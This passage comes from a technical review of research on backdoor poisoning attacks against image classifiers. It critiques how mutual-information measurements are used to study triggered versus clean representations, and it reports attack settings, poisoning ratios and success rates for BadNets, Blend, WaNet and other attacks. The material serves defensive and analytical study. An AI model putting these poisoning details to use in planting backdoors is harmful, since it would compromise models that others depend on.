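A mix of 4,500 images contains about 2,370 backdoored and 2,130 clean ones. Matching the sizes of the sets is sensible because estimates can change with the number of samples. A defender who doesn't know which images are poisoned can measure only the mixed class, not the backdoored and clean sets separately.

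Splitting up the target class is an older idea. *Demon in the Variant* (2019), which proposes a way to detect poisoned classes, treats each representation as the sum of a part specific to its class and a variation that follows the same pattern in all classes. An infected class has two class-specific parts, one for attack samples and one for normal samples. An analysis that assumes each class is a single group can miss the difference between them.

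### Splitting the target class by trigger

The values for the mixed class and its two parts are linked by an exact formula. Let B again be 1 for an image with the trigger and 0 for one without. The image determines B, because anyone who has the image can check whether it contains the trigger. By the chain rule, we can split the information that T provides about X and B together in two ways:

I(X,B;T) = I(X;T) + I(B;T|X) = I(B;T) + I(X;T|B).

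The term I(B;T|X) is what T adds to our knowledge of B once we know X. Since X already reveals B, this term is zero, and therefore

I(X;T) = I(B;T) + I(X;T|B).

I(B;T) measures how well the representation separates triggered images from clean ones. I(X;T|B) is the average of the mutual information between X and T within each of the two groups, weighted by group size. The proof doesn't depend on any property of the network, so the formula also holds when the network contains noise.

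In the full target class, 5,000 of the 9,500 images are backdoored, a share of 0.526. The separation term cannot exceed the entropy of B:

H(B) = −0.526 ln 0.526 − 0.474 ln 0.474 = 0.69 nats.

The value for the mixed class is therefore 0.526 times the backdoored value, plus 0.474 times the clean value, plus at most 0.69 nats. If both groups have 2 nats, the mixed class can have from 2 to 2.69 nats. The target class may therefore have a higher I(X;T) than other classes only because the network places the two groups in different regions, not because it keeps more information about each backdoored image.

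Such separation is common. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) compared supervised training with contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels to give altered versions of the same picture similar representations. Under supervised training, backdoored images and clean images of the target class formed well-separated clusters, even though they had the same label. If the noise is much smaller than the gap between such clusters, I(B;T) is close to its maximum. Under contrastive learning, the clusters overlapped heavily, so I(B;T) should be smaller.

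The formula also provides a check on published curves. For the Blend attack, Liu and colleagues report that I(X;T) ends near zero for backdoored samples, while the mixed target class becomes indistinguishable from the other classes. Suppose I(X;T) has the same value v for the clean samples of class 0 as for the other classes. Its value for the mixed class is then at most 0.69 + 0.474v, which can equal v only if v is at most 1.31 nats. If the clean curves ended clearly above 1.31 nats, at least one of the estimates would have to be wrong.

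### What I(T;Y_pred) measures

I(T;Y), the vertical axis of the information plane, is useless within a single class. Every image has the same label, so H(Y) is zero and I(T;Y) is also zero, whatever the network has learned.

Liu and colleagues replace the label with Y_pred, the network's ten output probabilities, and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 at the output layer. They interpret a higher I(T;Y_pred) for a class as a sign that the network is more certain of its predictions for that class.

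The simple cases in the table below can test this interpretation. In them, the network gives each triggered image a probability of 0.99 or 0.60 for one class and assigns the remaining probability to one other class. The noise is weak enough that these outputs remain distinguishable.

| Outputs for a group of triggered images | Average output entropy, in nats | Attack success rate | I(T;Y_pred), in nats |
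|---|---|---|---|
| All give the target class 0.99 | 0.06 | 100% | 0 |
| All give the target class 0.60 | 0.67 | 100% | 0 |
| Half give the target class 0.99, half 0.60 | 0.36 | 100% | ln 2 = 0.69 |
| Half give the target class 0.99, half give another class 0.99 | 0.06 | 50% | ln 2 = 0.69 |

The network in the first row is almost certain about every image, but I(T;Y_pred) is zero because all the outputs are the same. The value is also zero in the second row, where the network is much less certain. It is higher in the third row, although the network there is less certain on average than in the first. I(T;Y_pred) therefore tracks how much the outputs vary, and a low value does not mean that the network is uncertain.

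Mistakes by the network can also raise the mutual information. It is zero if the network gives every image in a clean class the same correct output, but rises to 0.325 nats if a tenth of those images instead get a single, clearly different wrong output.

Liu and colleagues attribute a low value for the label-consistent attack to its adversarial perturbations, which they say increase H(Y_pred|T), the uncertainty about the outputs once T is known. But the last layer calculates the outputs from T, so only the injected noise can leave that uncertainty. A more likely explanation is that the outputs for these images had become more alike.

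The certainty interpretation makes more sense for a whole dataset than for a single class. *Prototypical Cross-domain Self-supervised Learning for Few-shot Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021) uses a related quantity, the mutual information between an input and a predicted label drawn at random from the output probabilities. This equals the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Over ten classes, it is high when the network is confident about each image and uses all ten labels. Within one class, a good network gives every image the same label, so the entropy of the average prediction approaches zero, and so does the mutual information.

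Drawing a label from the list of probabilities discards some detail. In the third row of the table, the drawn label has only 0.14 nats of information about the image, while the full list has 0.69. The higher figure includes every distinguishable difference in confidence, even one that hardly affects the label.

Other researchers use the label version within a class to measure how similar the outputs are. Yang, Hamidi and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Mutual Information Constrained Deep Learning for Classification*, show that it equals the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between each image's output and the average output for the class, so a smaller value means more tightly concentrated outputs. In networks trained on ImageNet, the value fell as models within the same family grew larger. They also divided it by a measure of the separation between classes. This ratio had a correlation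 of 0.99 with the error rate, so the more accurate networks had lower ratios.

Ye, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Conditional Mutual Information Surrogate Loss for Deep Neural Classifiers*, found a similar pattern in several versions of ResNet, with a correlation of about −0.997 between the normalised value and accuracy. When they trained networks to minimise this value directly, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet rose from 76.24% to 79.01%. These studies use a different quantity from the one Liu and colleagues used, but they suggest that a low value within a class often accompanies good performance.

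A study could report the average output entropy and the attack success rate alongside I(T;Y_pred). When I(T;Y_pred) is low, low entropy and a high success rate would mean that the network confidently gives nearly all triggered images the same answer, while high entropy would mean that it is similarly unsure about all of them.

Reporting how much confidence varies between images would also help. *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing* (2020) points out that two networks can have the same average uncertainty while their confidence varies by very different amounts between images. It measures this variation as the entropy of the distribution of probabilities that a network assigns to the correct class. For triggered images, one could compute the same entropy using the probability of the target class.

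There is some evidence that networks are often confident about triggered images. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) plots the cross-entropy of training samples, which is −ln of the probability the network gives to each sample's training label. For classical attacks, poisoned samples clustered at low values in the backdoored network, so it gave their target label a high probability. For dynamic attacks, the values were more spread out. These results come from different networks, but they make it risky to interpret a low I(T;Y_pred) as a sign that the network is uncertain.

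### Ten source classes compared with one

Liu and colleagues compare the backdoored samples with clean samples from a single class. In a dirty-label attack, however, the backdoored samples come from ten source classes, with 500 images from each in the example. Even without the trigger, images of trucks, birds and ships vary more than images of trucks alone.

The formula used for the trigger shows how much this matters. The original image belongs to one source class C. If C can be read from the image even after the trigger is added, the same proof gives

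I(X;T) = I(C;T) + I(X;T|C).

C is constant within one clean class, so the first term is zero. For the backdoored set it can be as high as ln 10 = 2.30 nats. A network that ignored the trigger and represented triggered trucks exactly like clean ones could therefore have a value up to 2.30 nats higher for the backdoored set than for a clean class.

The same effect appears in InfoNCE's multiple-choice task. With 512 negatives from ten equally common classes, about 461 belong to a different class from the true image. A critic that recognises only the source class can rule these out, which reduces 513 candidates to about 52 and contributes 2.29 nats to the estimate. If the true image and all the negatives come from one clean class, recognising the class rules out none of them.

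For BadNets, Liu and colleagues found a higher I(X;T) for backdoored samples than for clean classes. They attribute this to the network having to represent both the trigger and the original content of each image. But every backdoored image has the same patch, so recognising it does not help to tell these images apart and adds nothing to I(X;T) within the set. The extra information must come from differences between the images, and the source class is an obvious candidate. WaNet's warping affects each image differently, so traces of the trigger could also vary.

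A fairer comparison would use an equally mixed set of clean images, with 500 from each of the ten classes. The network, the noise level, the estimator and the number of images would all stay the same. Suppose I(X;T) is 1.5 nats within each clean class, and the network separates the classes perfectly. The values might then be:

| Set of images | I(X;T), in nats |
|---|---|
| Clean images from one class | 1.50 |
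| Backdoored images from ten source classes | 2.50 |
| Clean images from the same ten classes | 3.80 |

The backdoored images seem to have 1 nat more information than images from one clean class, but they have 1.3 nats less than the mixed set. The choice of comparison set can therefore reverse the conclusion about whether the network discards information when an image contains the trigger.

Comparing the same images with and without the trigger would give a closer match. Training images are not ideal for this, because the network was trained on the poisoned ones only with the trigger and the false label. Test images avoid this problem because the network was trained on neither version, and CIFAR-10 has 10,000 of them, 1,000 per class. Another option is to compare triggered trucks with clean trucks, triggered birds with clean birds, and so on, then average the differences. This removes the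 effect of the source classes but leaves only 500 backdoored training images for each estimate.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Information Blackhole*, made a different kind of matched comparison. They studied point-cloud autoencoders, which compress a three-dimensional shape and then rebuild it. For each source class, they averaged the representations of the clean shapes and, separately, those of the triggered shapes. They then measured the distance between every pair of classes, once with the clean averages and once with the triggered averages, and calculated the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. A high correlation means that the triggered shapes preserve the relative positions of their source classes. This method does not measure mutual information, but both lists cover the same source classes, so neither has an advantage from greater variety.

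The lack of a matched set weakens some comparisons more than others. Mixing source classes can only increase I(X;T), so it cannot explain why Liu and colleagues find a lower value for the backdoored set than for a single clean class under Blend. The problem does not arise in the label-consistent attack, where all backdoored samples come from the target class. A difference between BadNets and the label-consistent attack may therefore partly reflect the number of source classes.

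### Two other pairs of variables

I(X;T) does not depend on which features distinguish the images, so it cannot show whether a network uses the same features to represent a triggered image and its clean original. Suppose a network sorts clean images into ten equal clusters by class, and their triggered copies into ten equal clusters by background brightness, which is unrelated to class. I(X;T) is then ln 10 for both sets, even though the representations of the triggered copies contain no information about class.

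A paired measurement can detect this. It estimates I(T;T′) over many pairs, where T is the representation of a clean image and T′ is the representation of the same image with the trigger. The result is zero in the brightness example and at least ln 10 if both representations reveal the class. Every modified copy contains the trigger, so the trigger's mere presence adds nothing to I(T;T′). Comparing each copy with its own original also removes the difference in source classes.

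*On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* estimates this quantity with a nearest-neighbour estimator and 2,000 pairs, and describes it as the proportion of the image's original features that survive. But the result is an amount of information, not a proportion, so a researcher needs a reference value to judge how much has been lost, such as the result for two separate noisy representations of the same clean image.

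The other quantity, I(T_l;Z), is the mutual information between a layer's output T_l and the network's final features Z. Han, Sun and colleagues (2024) apply it to encoders in *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders*. Encoders are networks that turn images into features for other programs to classify. They estimate I(T_l;Z) with MINE, separately for clean and poisoned images, and use the clean values to decide which layers to copy most closely when training a replacement network.

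Han and colleagues prove that the mutual information between a layer's output and the final features Z cannot fall from one layer to the next, because each layer passes its information on towards Z. In a network without noise, it cannot rise either, because every layer's output fully determines Z and the exact mutual information therefore equals the entropy of Z at every layer. If the estimates rise from layer to layer in such a network, this may only mean that the relationship is easier for the critic to learn in later layers.

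As with I(T;Y_pred), a value of I(T_l;Z) near zero for poisoned images may just mean that their final features are all alike. An early layer could still fully represent the truck, because I(T_l;Z) measures only the information that the layer shares with the final features.

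## What was measured for six attacks on image classifiers

Liu and colleagues trained networks on poisoned images and measured I(X;T) and I(T;Y_pred) at intervals throughout training. The curves differ greatly between attacks, which Liu and colleagues attribute to what the network represents when the trigger is present. They think it represents both the trigger and the image's original content in some attacks, and only the trigger in others. Some of their measurements fit this explanation better than others.

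### Training and measurement

Most of the results come from CIFAR-10. The second dataset is SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. Some digits are much more common than others in SVHN, so Liu and colleagues balanced the classes by taking the first 4,000 images of each digit, 40,000 in all.

The main network was ResNet-18. Its standard version begins by shrinking the image, which suits large photographs but loses detail in images of 32 by 32 pixels. Liu and colleagues therefore used smaller filters in the first layer and removed the pooling step that follows it. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 after the activations in each residual block (a group of layers that adds its input back to its output). Test accuracy stayed above 90% despite the noise. They treated a second network, the older and simpler VGG16, in the same way.

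Each network trained for 120 passes through the data, without augmentation. Most training on images like these uses augmentation, which shifts or flips each picture at random on every pass. Without it, a fixed trigger always covers the same pixels, and the network can memorise individual images more easily, so the results may not carry over to networks trained with augmentation.

The dirty-label attacks used poisoning ratios of 10% and 1%. The label-consistent attack (LC) used 25% and 10% of the target class. Liu and colleagues chose these ratios to give comparable attack success rates, but they do not list the rates alongside their results, so readers cannot check how well each backdoor worked in these noisy networks.

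They estimated mutual information at selected points in four phases of training, which they call early learning, transition, compression and convergence. They also plotted the representations with t-SNE, which places high-dimensional points on a flat plot and tries to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours. Such plots can reveal clusters, but the size of a cluster on the plot is a poor guide to its true size. The plots therefore cannot show whether a cluster is narrow compared with the noise, and that determines I(X;T).

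Liu and colleagues present their results mainly as curves and describe them in words, with few numerical values. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at the higher poisoning ratios, the backdoored samples ended training as follows:

| Attack | I(X;T) | I(T;Y_pred) | Position in the t-SNE plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | above the clean classes | about the same as clean samples | separate cluster with sub-clusters |
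| Blend | nearly zero | below clean samples | small, compact, detached cluster |
| WaNet | higher than for Blend | below clean samples | separate but loose cluster |
| LC | below clean samples | slightly below clean samples | merged into the target class |
| Adap-Blend and FTrojan | no curve | no curve | no plot |

### BadNets

With BadNets, I(X;T) for the backdoored samples rose steeply early in training, fell during compression, and ended above the value for the clean classes. On the t-SNE plots, these samples quickly formed their own cluster, which later split into sub-clusters. Liu and colleagues conclude that the network first learns the patch, which is simple and always the same, creating the cluster, and then learns the varied content of the images, creating the sub-clusters.

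The first step does not explain the early rise in I(X;T). All the backdoored samples have the same patch, so I(X;T) would be close to zero if the network had learned only the patch. The steep rise means that the representations already differed between images, so they must have contained information about the images' content while the cluster was still forming.

An experiment with a different purpose also suggests that networks represent the content early. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a two-layer branch to a small network that led straight from the image to the classifier. They trained this short branch and the deeper original branch together on BadNets images and averaged their outputs. After one pass through the data, most of the poisoned samples formed a tight cluster in the short branch, but in the original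 branch they were scattered, often near their true classes. A network can therefore learn the trigger and the content at the same time. However, the short branch took over much of the trigger detection, and an ordinary network has no such branch.

The sub-clusters may form because the backdoored samples come from ten source classes. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, showed that a network can keep classes apart even when they share a label. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five new labels. By the end of training, the last-layer representations formed five clusters, one per label, and each cluster contained two sub-clusters that matched the original classes.

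The sub-clusters were still there after 1,000 passes through the data. Yang and colleagues also ran a clustering method on the representations to recover the ten original classes without using labels for them. A linear classifier trained on the recovered classes reached more than 93% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, about what the same network normally achieves with all ten labels.

None of these images had a trigger. In a BadNets dataset, label 0 also covers several kinds of image: clean images of class 0 and triggered images from all ten classes. We would expect such a mixture to form sub-clusters whatever the trigger looks like. Liu and colleagues could have tested this by checking whether each sub-cluster corresponds to one source class, but they report no such check.

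This explanation supports part of their conclusion. If I(X;T) is high because the network still separates triggered trucks from triggered birds, some of the original content has survived. But comparing with a single clean class does not show that the network keeps more information about a triggered truck than about a clean one, since having ten source classes can by itself add as much as 2.30 nats.

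*Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) reports a related effect in neural collapse, the usual tendency of representations of images with the same label to draw together towards a single point late in training. Every backdoored network in the study collapsed less than clean networks on at least one measure, and none collapsed more on any measure. This is consistent with a target class that stays spread out because it contains images of several kinds, but it does not show whether the trigger or the mixture of source classes is responsible.

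### Blend

For the Blend attack, I(X;T) was lower for backdoored samples than for clean ones throughout training and approached zero by the end. The backdoored samples soon formed a compact cluster away from the clean images of the target class, and stayed there. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the overlay, which covers the whole image and weakens its content, so the network quickly discards what is left and keeps only the trigger.

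The mixture of source classes cannot explain this result, because it can only raise I(X;T). A value near zero means the network barely separated the ten classes at this noise level. If the true value were 0.1 nats, then by Fano's inequality no classifier could identify the source class from the noisy representation more than about 26% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

Comparing BadNets with Blend is fairer than comparing BadNets with a clean class, because both backdoored sets have the same number of images from the same source classes. The network, noise level and estimator are also the same, so the main difference is the trigger. InfoNCE can miss information that its critic fails to detect, so the low value for Blend could in principle be an error. But the same type of critic detected information in the BadNets samples, and a faint overlay identical on every image should not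 make the images much harder to tell apart.

Liu and colleagues' explanation for the loss of content is less convincing, because the overlay is usually faint. Qi and colleagues tested the attack with an overlay weight of 0.2, which leaves the original picture with 80% of its contrast. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence that triggered images remain recognisable. It tested twelve attacks, including Blend, against sixteen defences, and recorded how often the network assigned a triggered test image to the target class and how often it assigned it to its original class. On CIFAR-10, the two shares added up to nearly 100% for most pairs of attack and defence, so when a defence stopped the network from choosing the target class, the network usually recognised the original object instead.

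Blend was among the hardest attacks for the defences to remove, so it provided fewer such cases than BadNets. Even so, the backdoored network probably learned to ignore content that was still present under the overlay, because the overlay alone was enough to predict the label. The BadNets patch was also enough to predict the label, but the network did not discard the content there. This difference may be because a patch changes the features only in one corner of the image, while an overlay changes them at every position. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation, which they could have done by gradually enlarging the patch or by confining the overlay to one corner.

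The t-SNE plots for Blend also seem to conflict with an earlier result. Qi and colleagues used a silhouette score to measure how well the representations of poisoned and clean samples separate within the target class. The score is higher when points are closer to their own group than to the other. Of the six existing attacks they tested, BadNets had the highest score (0.47) and Blend the lowest (0.26). Liu and colleagues describe the opposite tendency, with BadNets well integrated into the network and Blend detached.

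Qi and colleagues poisoned only 150 images, used a smaller ResNet and added no noise. They also measured how far apart the clean and poisoned groups are, whereas I(X;T) within one group depends only on how spread out that group is. When Liu and colleagues describe BadNets as well integrated, they mean that its curves resemble those of clean samples. In their t-SNE plots, the BadNets samples still form a separate cluster.

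### WaNet

WaNet bends the image slightly. Early in training, I(X;T) followed similar curves for backdoored and clean samples, and the two were mixed on the t-SNE plot. During compression, I(X;T) for the backdoored samples fell moderately and ended above the value for Blend. These samples formed their own, looser cluster.

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference from Blend to WaNet's trigger being subtle and localised, which they say lets the content survive for longer. The warping is subtle but not confined to one area, and Wu and colleagues classify both WaNet and Blend as attacks that alter the whole image. They also note that WaNet's changes are specific to each image, so some of the information in the WaNet samples may be about the trigger's effect and not the object.

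The result may also depend on how Liu and colleagues built the dataset. According to Zhu and colleagues, WaNet normally includes an additional group of warped images with correct labels, equal to 20% of the training set. These images prevent the network from assigning everything that looks warped to class 0, so it must still use the image content. Liu and colleagues don't mention such images in their list of attack settings. The higher I(X;T) could result from the extra labels if they included these images; otherwise, their version of WaNet is simpler than the usual one.

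### The label-consistent attack

In CIFAR-10, class 0 contains aeroplanes, so a poisoning ratio of 25% for LC means 1,250 poisoned aeroplanes and 3,750 clean ones. At the start of training, I(X;T) was higher for the target class as a whole than for the other classes. Later, the value for the backdoored samples fell below the value for clean samples. On the t-SNE plots, the backdoored samples were at first scattered among the clusters of other classes but gradually joined the target class's cluster.

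Liu and colleagues explain the backdoored samples' I(X;T) in two different ways. When they discuss the curves, they say the network comes to rely on the patch and discards the original content, which lowers I(X;T). When they discuss the t-SNE plots, they say the samples merge into the target class while bringing in features from several classes, which raises I(X;T) for both the target class and the backdoored samples. The second explanation conflicts with their measurement that the backdoored samples end with lower I(X;T) than the clean ones.

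It also gets the effect of merging backwards. If images start out scattered among several clusters and end up in one, they become harder to distinguish, so I(X;T) over those images should fall. The plots and curves therefore agree, and only the explanation is wrong. The scattering probably comes from the adversarial perturbation, which makes an aeroplane look like something else to a partly trained network.

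The explanation based on the patch also has a problem. If the network represented the poisoned images by the patch alone, we might expect them to form a separate cluster, as poisoned images did with Blend. Instead they joined the clean aeroplanes, which suggests that the two groups came to share features. The measurements imply only that the poisoned aeroplanes ended up closer to one another than the clean ones did. Reliance on the patch could cause this, but so could an ordinary tightening of the class.

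Liu and colleagues attribute the early excess in the target class to the greater variety of the backdoored samples, but the separation of poisoned from clean aeroplanes can by itself add as much as 0.56 nats to the value for the whole class.

LC does not mix source classes, but the number of images might still distort its comparison with clean samples. The target class has three times as many clean images as backdoored ones, and InfoNCE tends to give lower estimates with fewer samples. Liu and colleagues could check for this by repeating the estimate on 1,250 clean aeroplane images.

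### Adap-Blend and FTrojan

Liu and colleagues trained networks with all six attacks but show curves and plots for only four. For the other two, Adap-Blend and FTrojan, they report summary figures for CIFAR-10 at a poisoning ratio of 10%. These figures are the average gaps between the target class and the clean classes, after rescaling, and are used to calculate a score of how well an attack blends in. For I(X;T), the gap was 0.53 for Adap-Blend and 0.42 for FTrojan. For I(T;Y_pred), it was 0.42 for Adap-Blend and 0.68 for FTrojan, the largest of all six attacks.

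The gaps are absolute values, so a gap of 0.53 could mean that the target class had either more or less information than the others. They also combine the clean samples, the backdoored samples and the whole target class. Readers therefore can't tell from the gaps whether the network kept the content of Adap-Blend or FTrojan images.

This is unfortunate for Adap-Blend, which would have been the best test of the whole explanation. Half of its triggered images keep their true labels, so the trigger alone does not determine the label. Qi and colleagues predicted that the network would then have to combine the trigger with the image's content. If they are right, and if a low I(X;T) for Blend means that the network keeps only the trigger, I(X;T) should be clearly higher for Adap-Blend. The silhouette scores, 0.11 for Adap-Blend and 0.26 for Blend, give the prediction some support.

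The test would work best with few poisoned images. Qi and colleagues found that the attack became much easier to detect when they used 1,000 poisoned images with the target label. With that many, the network learned a strong signal for the trigger despite the correctly labelled images. A poisoning ratio of 10% on CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images.

### A poisoning ratio of 1%

At the lower ratios, Liu and colleagues report three changes. First, I(X;T) for the whole target class became almost the same as for the other classes, for every attack. This would happen even if the network treated each backdoored image as before. At a ratio of 1%, backdoored samples make up only 9% of the target class, compared with 53% at 10%, so they have little effect on the class's I(X;T). Separating them from the clean samples can add at most 0.31 nats.

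Second, I(X;T) for the backdoored samples fell rapidly to nearly zero for both Blend and WaNet. This repeats the earlier result for Blend but is a clear change for WaNet, where the network had kept a moderate amount of information at 10%.

An I(X;T) near zero means that the network gives all the backdoored images almost the same representation, and the trigger is the obvious thing they have in common. If the estimates are right, the network therefore responds to the trigger very strongly. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that faint triggers contribute too little to the representation when they are rare, so the network tends to lose them during compression. But a network that did not detect the warping would represent a warped truck like any other truck, so the backdoored samples would be spread over ten classes and I(X;T) would be high.

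The estimates may be wrong, since each is based on only 500 images. InfoNCE uses 512 negatives for each true pair, so some images must appear more than once among the negatives unless Liu and colleagues changed the setting. But the BadNets set at 1% and the LC set at 10% of the target class also contain 500 images each, and Liu and colleagues do not report that I(X;T) fell to nearly zero for these. A shortage of images alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result for Blend and WaNet, although it can affect some distributions more than others.

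Third, I(T;Y_pred) fell markedly for the backdoored samples of BadNets and LC. Liu and colleagues argue that these samples come from several classes, and that with fewer examples the network has difficulty linking such varied content to the target class. This explanation cannot apply to LC, whose samples all come from the target class. Liu and colleagues also interpret the fall as a loss of confidence, but I(T;Y_pred) does not measure confidence within a single class.

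It would help to know how well the attacks worked at these ratios, because Wu and colleagues found that attack success usually rises with the poisoning ratio over a range of 0.1% to 10%. BadNets and Blend probably still worked with 500 images, since Qi and colleagues reached success rates of 99.9% with BadNets and 89.0% with Blend using only 150, though in networks without added noise.

It is much less certain that the LC attack worked. Zhu and colleagues reached a success rate of only 1.78% when they poisoned 10% of the target class, and they had to poison half of it for their main experiments. But Turner and colleagues passed 50% on half of the CIFAR-10 classes with only 75 poisoned images, or 1.5% of the class. They also found that stronger perturbations made the attack more successful, so the outcome depends heavily on such settings. If the attack failed in Liu and colleagues' networks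 at the lower ratio, their LC curves describe images with a harmless patch rather than a working backdoor.

### A second dataset, a second network and less noise

Liu and colleagues repeated the measurements for BadNets, Blend, WaNet and LC on SVHN at the higher poisoning ratios. They report similar trends and suggest that the effects do not depend on the dataset. Two datasets are too few to establish this, especially as both consist of small colour images in ten classes. The largest average gap in I(X;T) between the target class and the clean classes also came from different attacks, LC on CIFAR-10 and BadNets on SVHN.

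Changing the network made more difference. I(X;T) for the BadNets samples was closer to the value for clean samples in VGG16 than in ResNet-18. Liu and colleagues suggest that VGG16 is worse at separating the trigger from the content. However, I(X;T) would also change if the networks retained different amounts of content or if their activations differed in scale, and Liu and colleagues do not report the scale of activations for either network.

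For Blend and WaNet, I(T;Y_pred) was higher in VGG16 than they had expected. They conclude that VGG16 relies more on the content that remains in the image. But I(T;Y_pred) is an unreliable sign of this. T includes the added noise as well as the network's response to the image, and the noise also affects the outputs, so T and Y_pred can share information unrelated to the content. Results for LC were similar in both networks.

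Finally, Liu and colleagues reduced the noise from 0.4 to 0.2 on CIFAR-10. All values of I(X;T) rose, as expected, but the curves kept the same shapes, including the rise and fall for BadNets and the rapid fall for Blend. They take this as evidence that their findings do not depend on the noise level.

The comparison is useful, particularly for Blend, because halving the noise should have a large effect when mutual information is low. If a single Gaussian activation has very little mutual information with the input, halving the noise makes it almost four times as large, for example raising it from 0.05 to about 0.18 nats. If the images had been only just too close together to distinguish at a noise level of 0.4, the curve for Blend should have risen noticeably at 0.2. Liu and colleagues still describe a rapid compression, but they don't give the final values, so we can't calculate how tightly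 the images were packed. A factor of two is also a narrow range of noise levels, although in Goldfeld and colleagues' noisy networks a change of that size was enough to make compression almost disappear.

### How far single runs can be trusted

Liu and colleagues mention no repeated training runs and give no margins of error for the summary figures in their table, whereas Qi and colleagues averaged their results over three runs. A network's final representations depend on its random starting weights, the order of the training images and the choice of images to poison, and the InfoNCE critic adds more randomness. Without repeats, nobody can tell how much a curve would change if Liu and colleagues ran the experiment again.

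The additional experiments partly make up for this, because each new dataset, network or noise level required a new training run. I(X;T) was low for Blend at both poisoning ratios and both noise levels, and Liu and colleagues report similar trends on SVHN and in VGG16. Such a consistent result is hard to attribute to chance. The difference between Blend and BadNets is also large. I(X;T) ended near zero for Blend and above the clean classes for BadNets, although both sets of samples came from the same mixture of source classes. This difference is the finding most likely to hold with a different estimator, though nobody has yet tried one.

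The evidence that BadNets has a higher value than clean classes is much weaker. The difference shrank in VGG16, and the mixture of source classes could explain all of it. The lower value for LC is more consistent across datasets and networks, but it could partly reflect the smaller number of poisoned images, and Liu and colleagues do not report how large the difference was. WaNet's value was intermediate only at the higher poisoning ratio. The differences in I(T;Y_pred) may well be real for Blend and WaNet, but they do not show that the network was less certain about the triggered images.

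## How much of the original input survives in a triggered representation

Liu and colleagues based their findings about surviving input content on one quantity, I(X;T), in classifiers trained with labels. Three other studies examined triggered inputs in different kinds of network and with different measures. Comparing the studies can help separate the effects of the trigger, the task and the measurement.

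### Training with and without labels

The earliest of the three papers, *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023), compares two ways of training a ResNet-18 on poisoned images. Supervised training uses the labels, while contrastive training teaches the network to give altered versions of the same picture similar representations. Some contrastive methods also push the representations of different pictures apart. After contrastive training, a small classifier learns the classes from the representations.

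The researchers used the same trigger in both cases, a fixed boost to certain frequencies in the colour channels, which spreads over the whole image. They poisoned 1% of the training set, using only images from the target class. They then varied the strength of the boost from 0 to 1,000 and estimated I(T;T′), the mutual information between the representations of clean images and of their triggered copies. For this they used a version of the KSG nearest-neighbour method with 2,000 pairs and k = 5.

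As the trigger grew stronger in supervised training, the attack success rate rose rapidly to about 100% and stayed there, while I(T;T′) quickly fell to its minimum. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed. In contrastive training, I(T;T′) declined gradually, and the attack success rate rose and then dropped sharply. The attack therefore worked best while the representations still contained some of the image's content.

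The researchers attribute the difference to the lack of labels. In supervised training, the label links the trigger directly to the target class. In contrastive training, the trigger links the poisoned images to one another, and only their content links them to the clean images of the target class. A trigger that is too weak fails to link the poisoned images to one another, and if it is too strong, the content no longer keeps the triggered images close to the target class.

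Success also rose and fell with a square patch in place of the frequency trigger. The table gives attack success rates for three contrastive methods:

| Side of the patch, in pixels | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 10.7% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 57.0% | 34.6% | 45.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 65.6% | 64.3% |
| 15 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| 20 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

Random guessing would give about 10%, so with the largest patches the network assigned almost every triggered image to a class other than the target. The researchers report no mutual information for the patches, so these figures support only the part of the explanation about attack success.

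### Are triggered images close to the target class?

The same study supports its explanation with an entanglement ratio, which is the share of clean target-class images' nearest neighbours that carry the trigger. The researchers looked for these neighbours in a pool that contained equal numbers of images from every class, plus as many triggered images as there were images in each class. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, chance alone would give a ratio of one in eleven, or 9%.

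Triggered images were much more common among the neighbours after contrastive training than after supervised training, where they were about as rare as images of any other wrong class. With MoCo on CIFAR-100, they made up around 31% of the neighbours, about the same share as clean images of the target class. Chance would give 1%, since the dataset has 100 classes. Their share rose and fell with the strength of the trigger, much as attack success did.

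The sample sizes raise a question about the 31%. The researchers report 800 images per class for the pool and 1,000 clean target images for the test, but CIFAR-100 has only 600 images per class. They must have used fewer images for that dataset or repeated some.

The ratio's implications for content depend on which classes of images carried the trigger, which the study doesn't specify. If they were aeroplanes, like the poisoned training images for CIFAR-10, their closeness to clean aeroplanes could simply mean that the network still recognised them. If they were trucks and birds, the same ratio would mean that the trigger had moved them away from their own classes, which is closer to a loss of content.

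Contrastive training also packed triggered images closely together, even though some content remained, as measured by I(T;T′). In a SimCLR network, the average distance between two triggered images was smaller than the average within any clean class, so triggered images were not simply mixed in with the target class.

### What the nearest-neighbour estimate responds to

At a trigger strength of zero, each clean image and its copy are identical. The researchers describe no added noise, so the exact mutual information is at least ln 2,000 = 7.60 nats. But with N = 2,000 and k = 5, the standard form of their formula cannot exceed 5.89 nats, so the curves start near an upper limit set by the sample size and k.

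The exact mutual information would stay high as the trigger grew, but the estimate falls when images that are neighbours without the trigger stop being neighbours with it. Shrinking the whole triggered cluster would not lower the estimate, because this version of the formula measures neighbourhood size separately for T and T′. The fall in supervised training therefore suggests that the triggered images lost the arrangement they had without the trigger, rather than just moving closer together.

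The number of dimensions is a serious problem. The last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 has 512 units, so each pair has 1,024 coordinates, far above the limit of around ten that Abdelaleem and colleagues give for such methods. Trained representations may vary in far fewer directions than they have units, which would reduce the problem, but the number of directions may differ between the two training methods. The shape of each curve is therefore more trustworthy than the gap between the curves.

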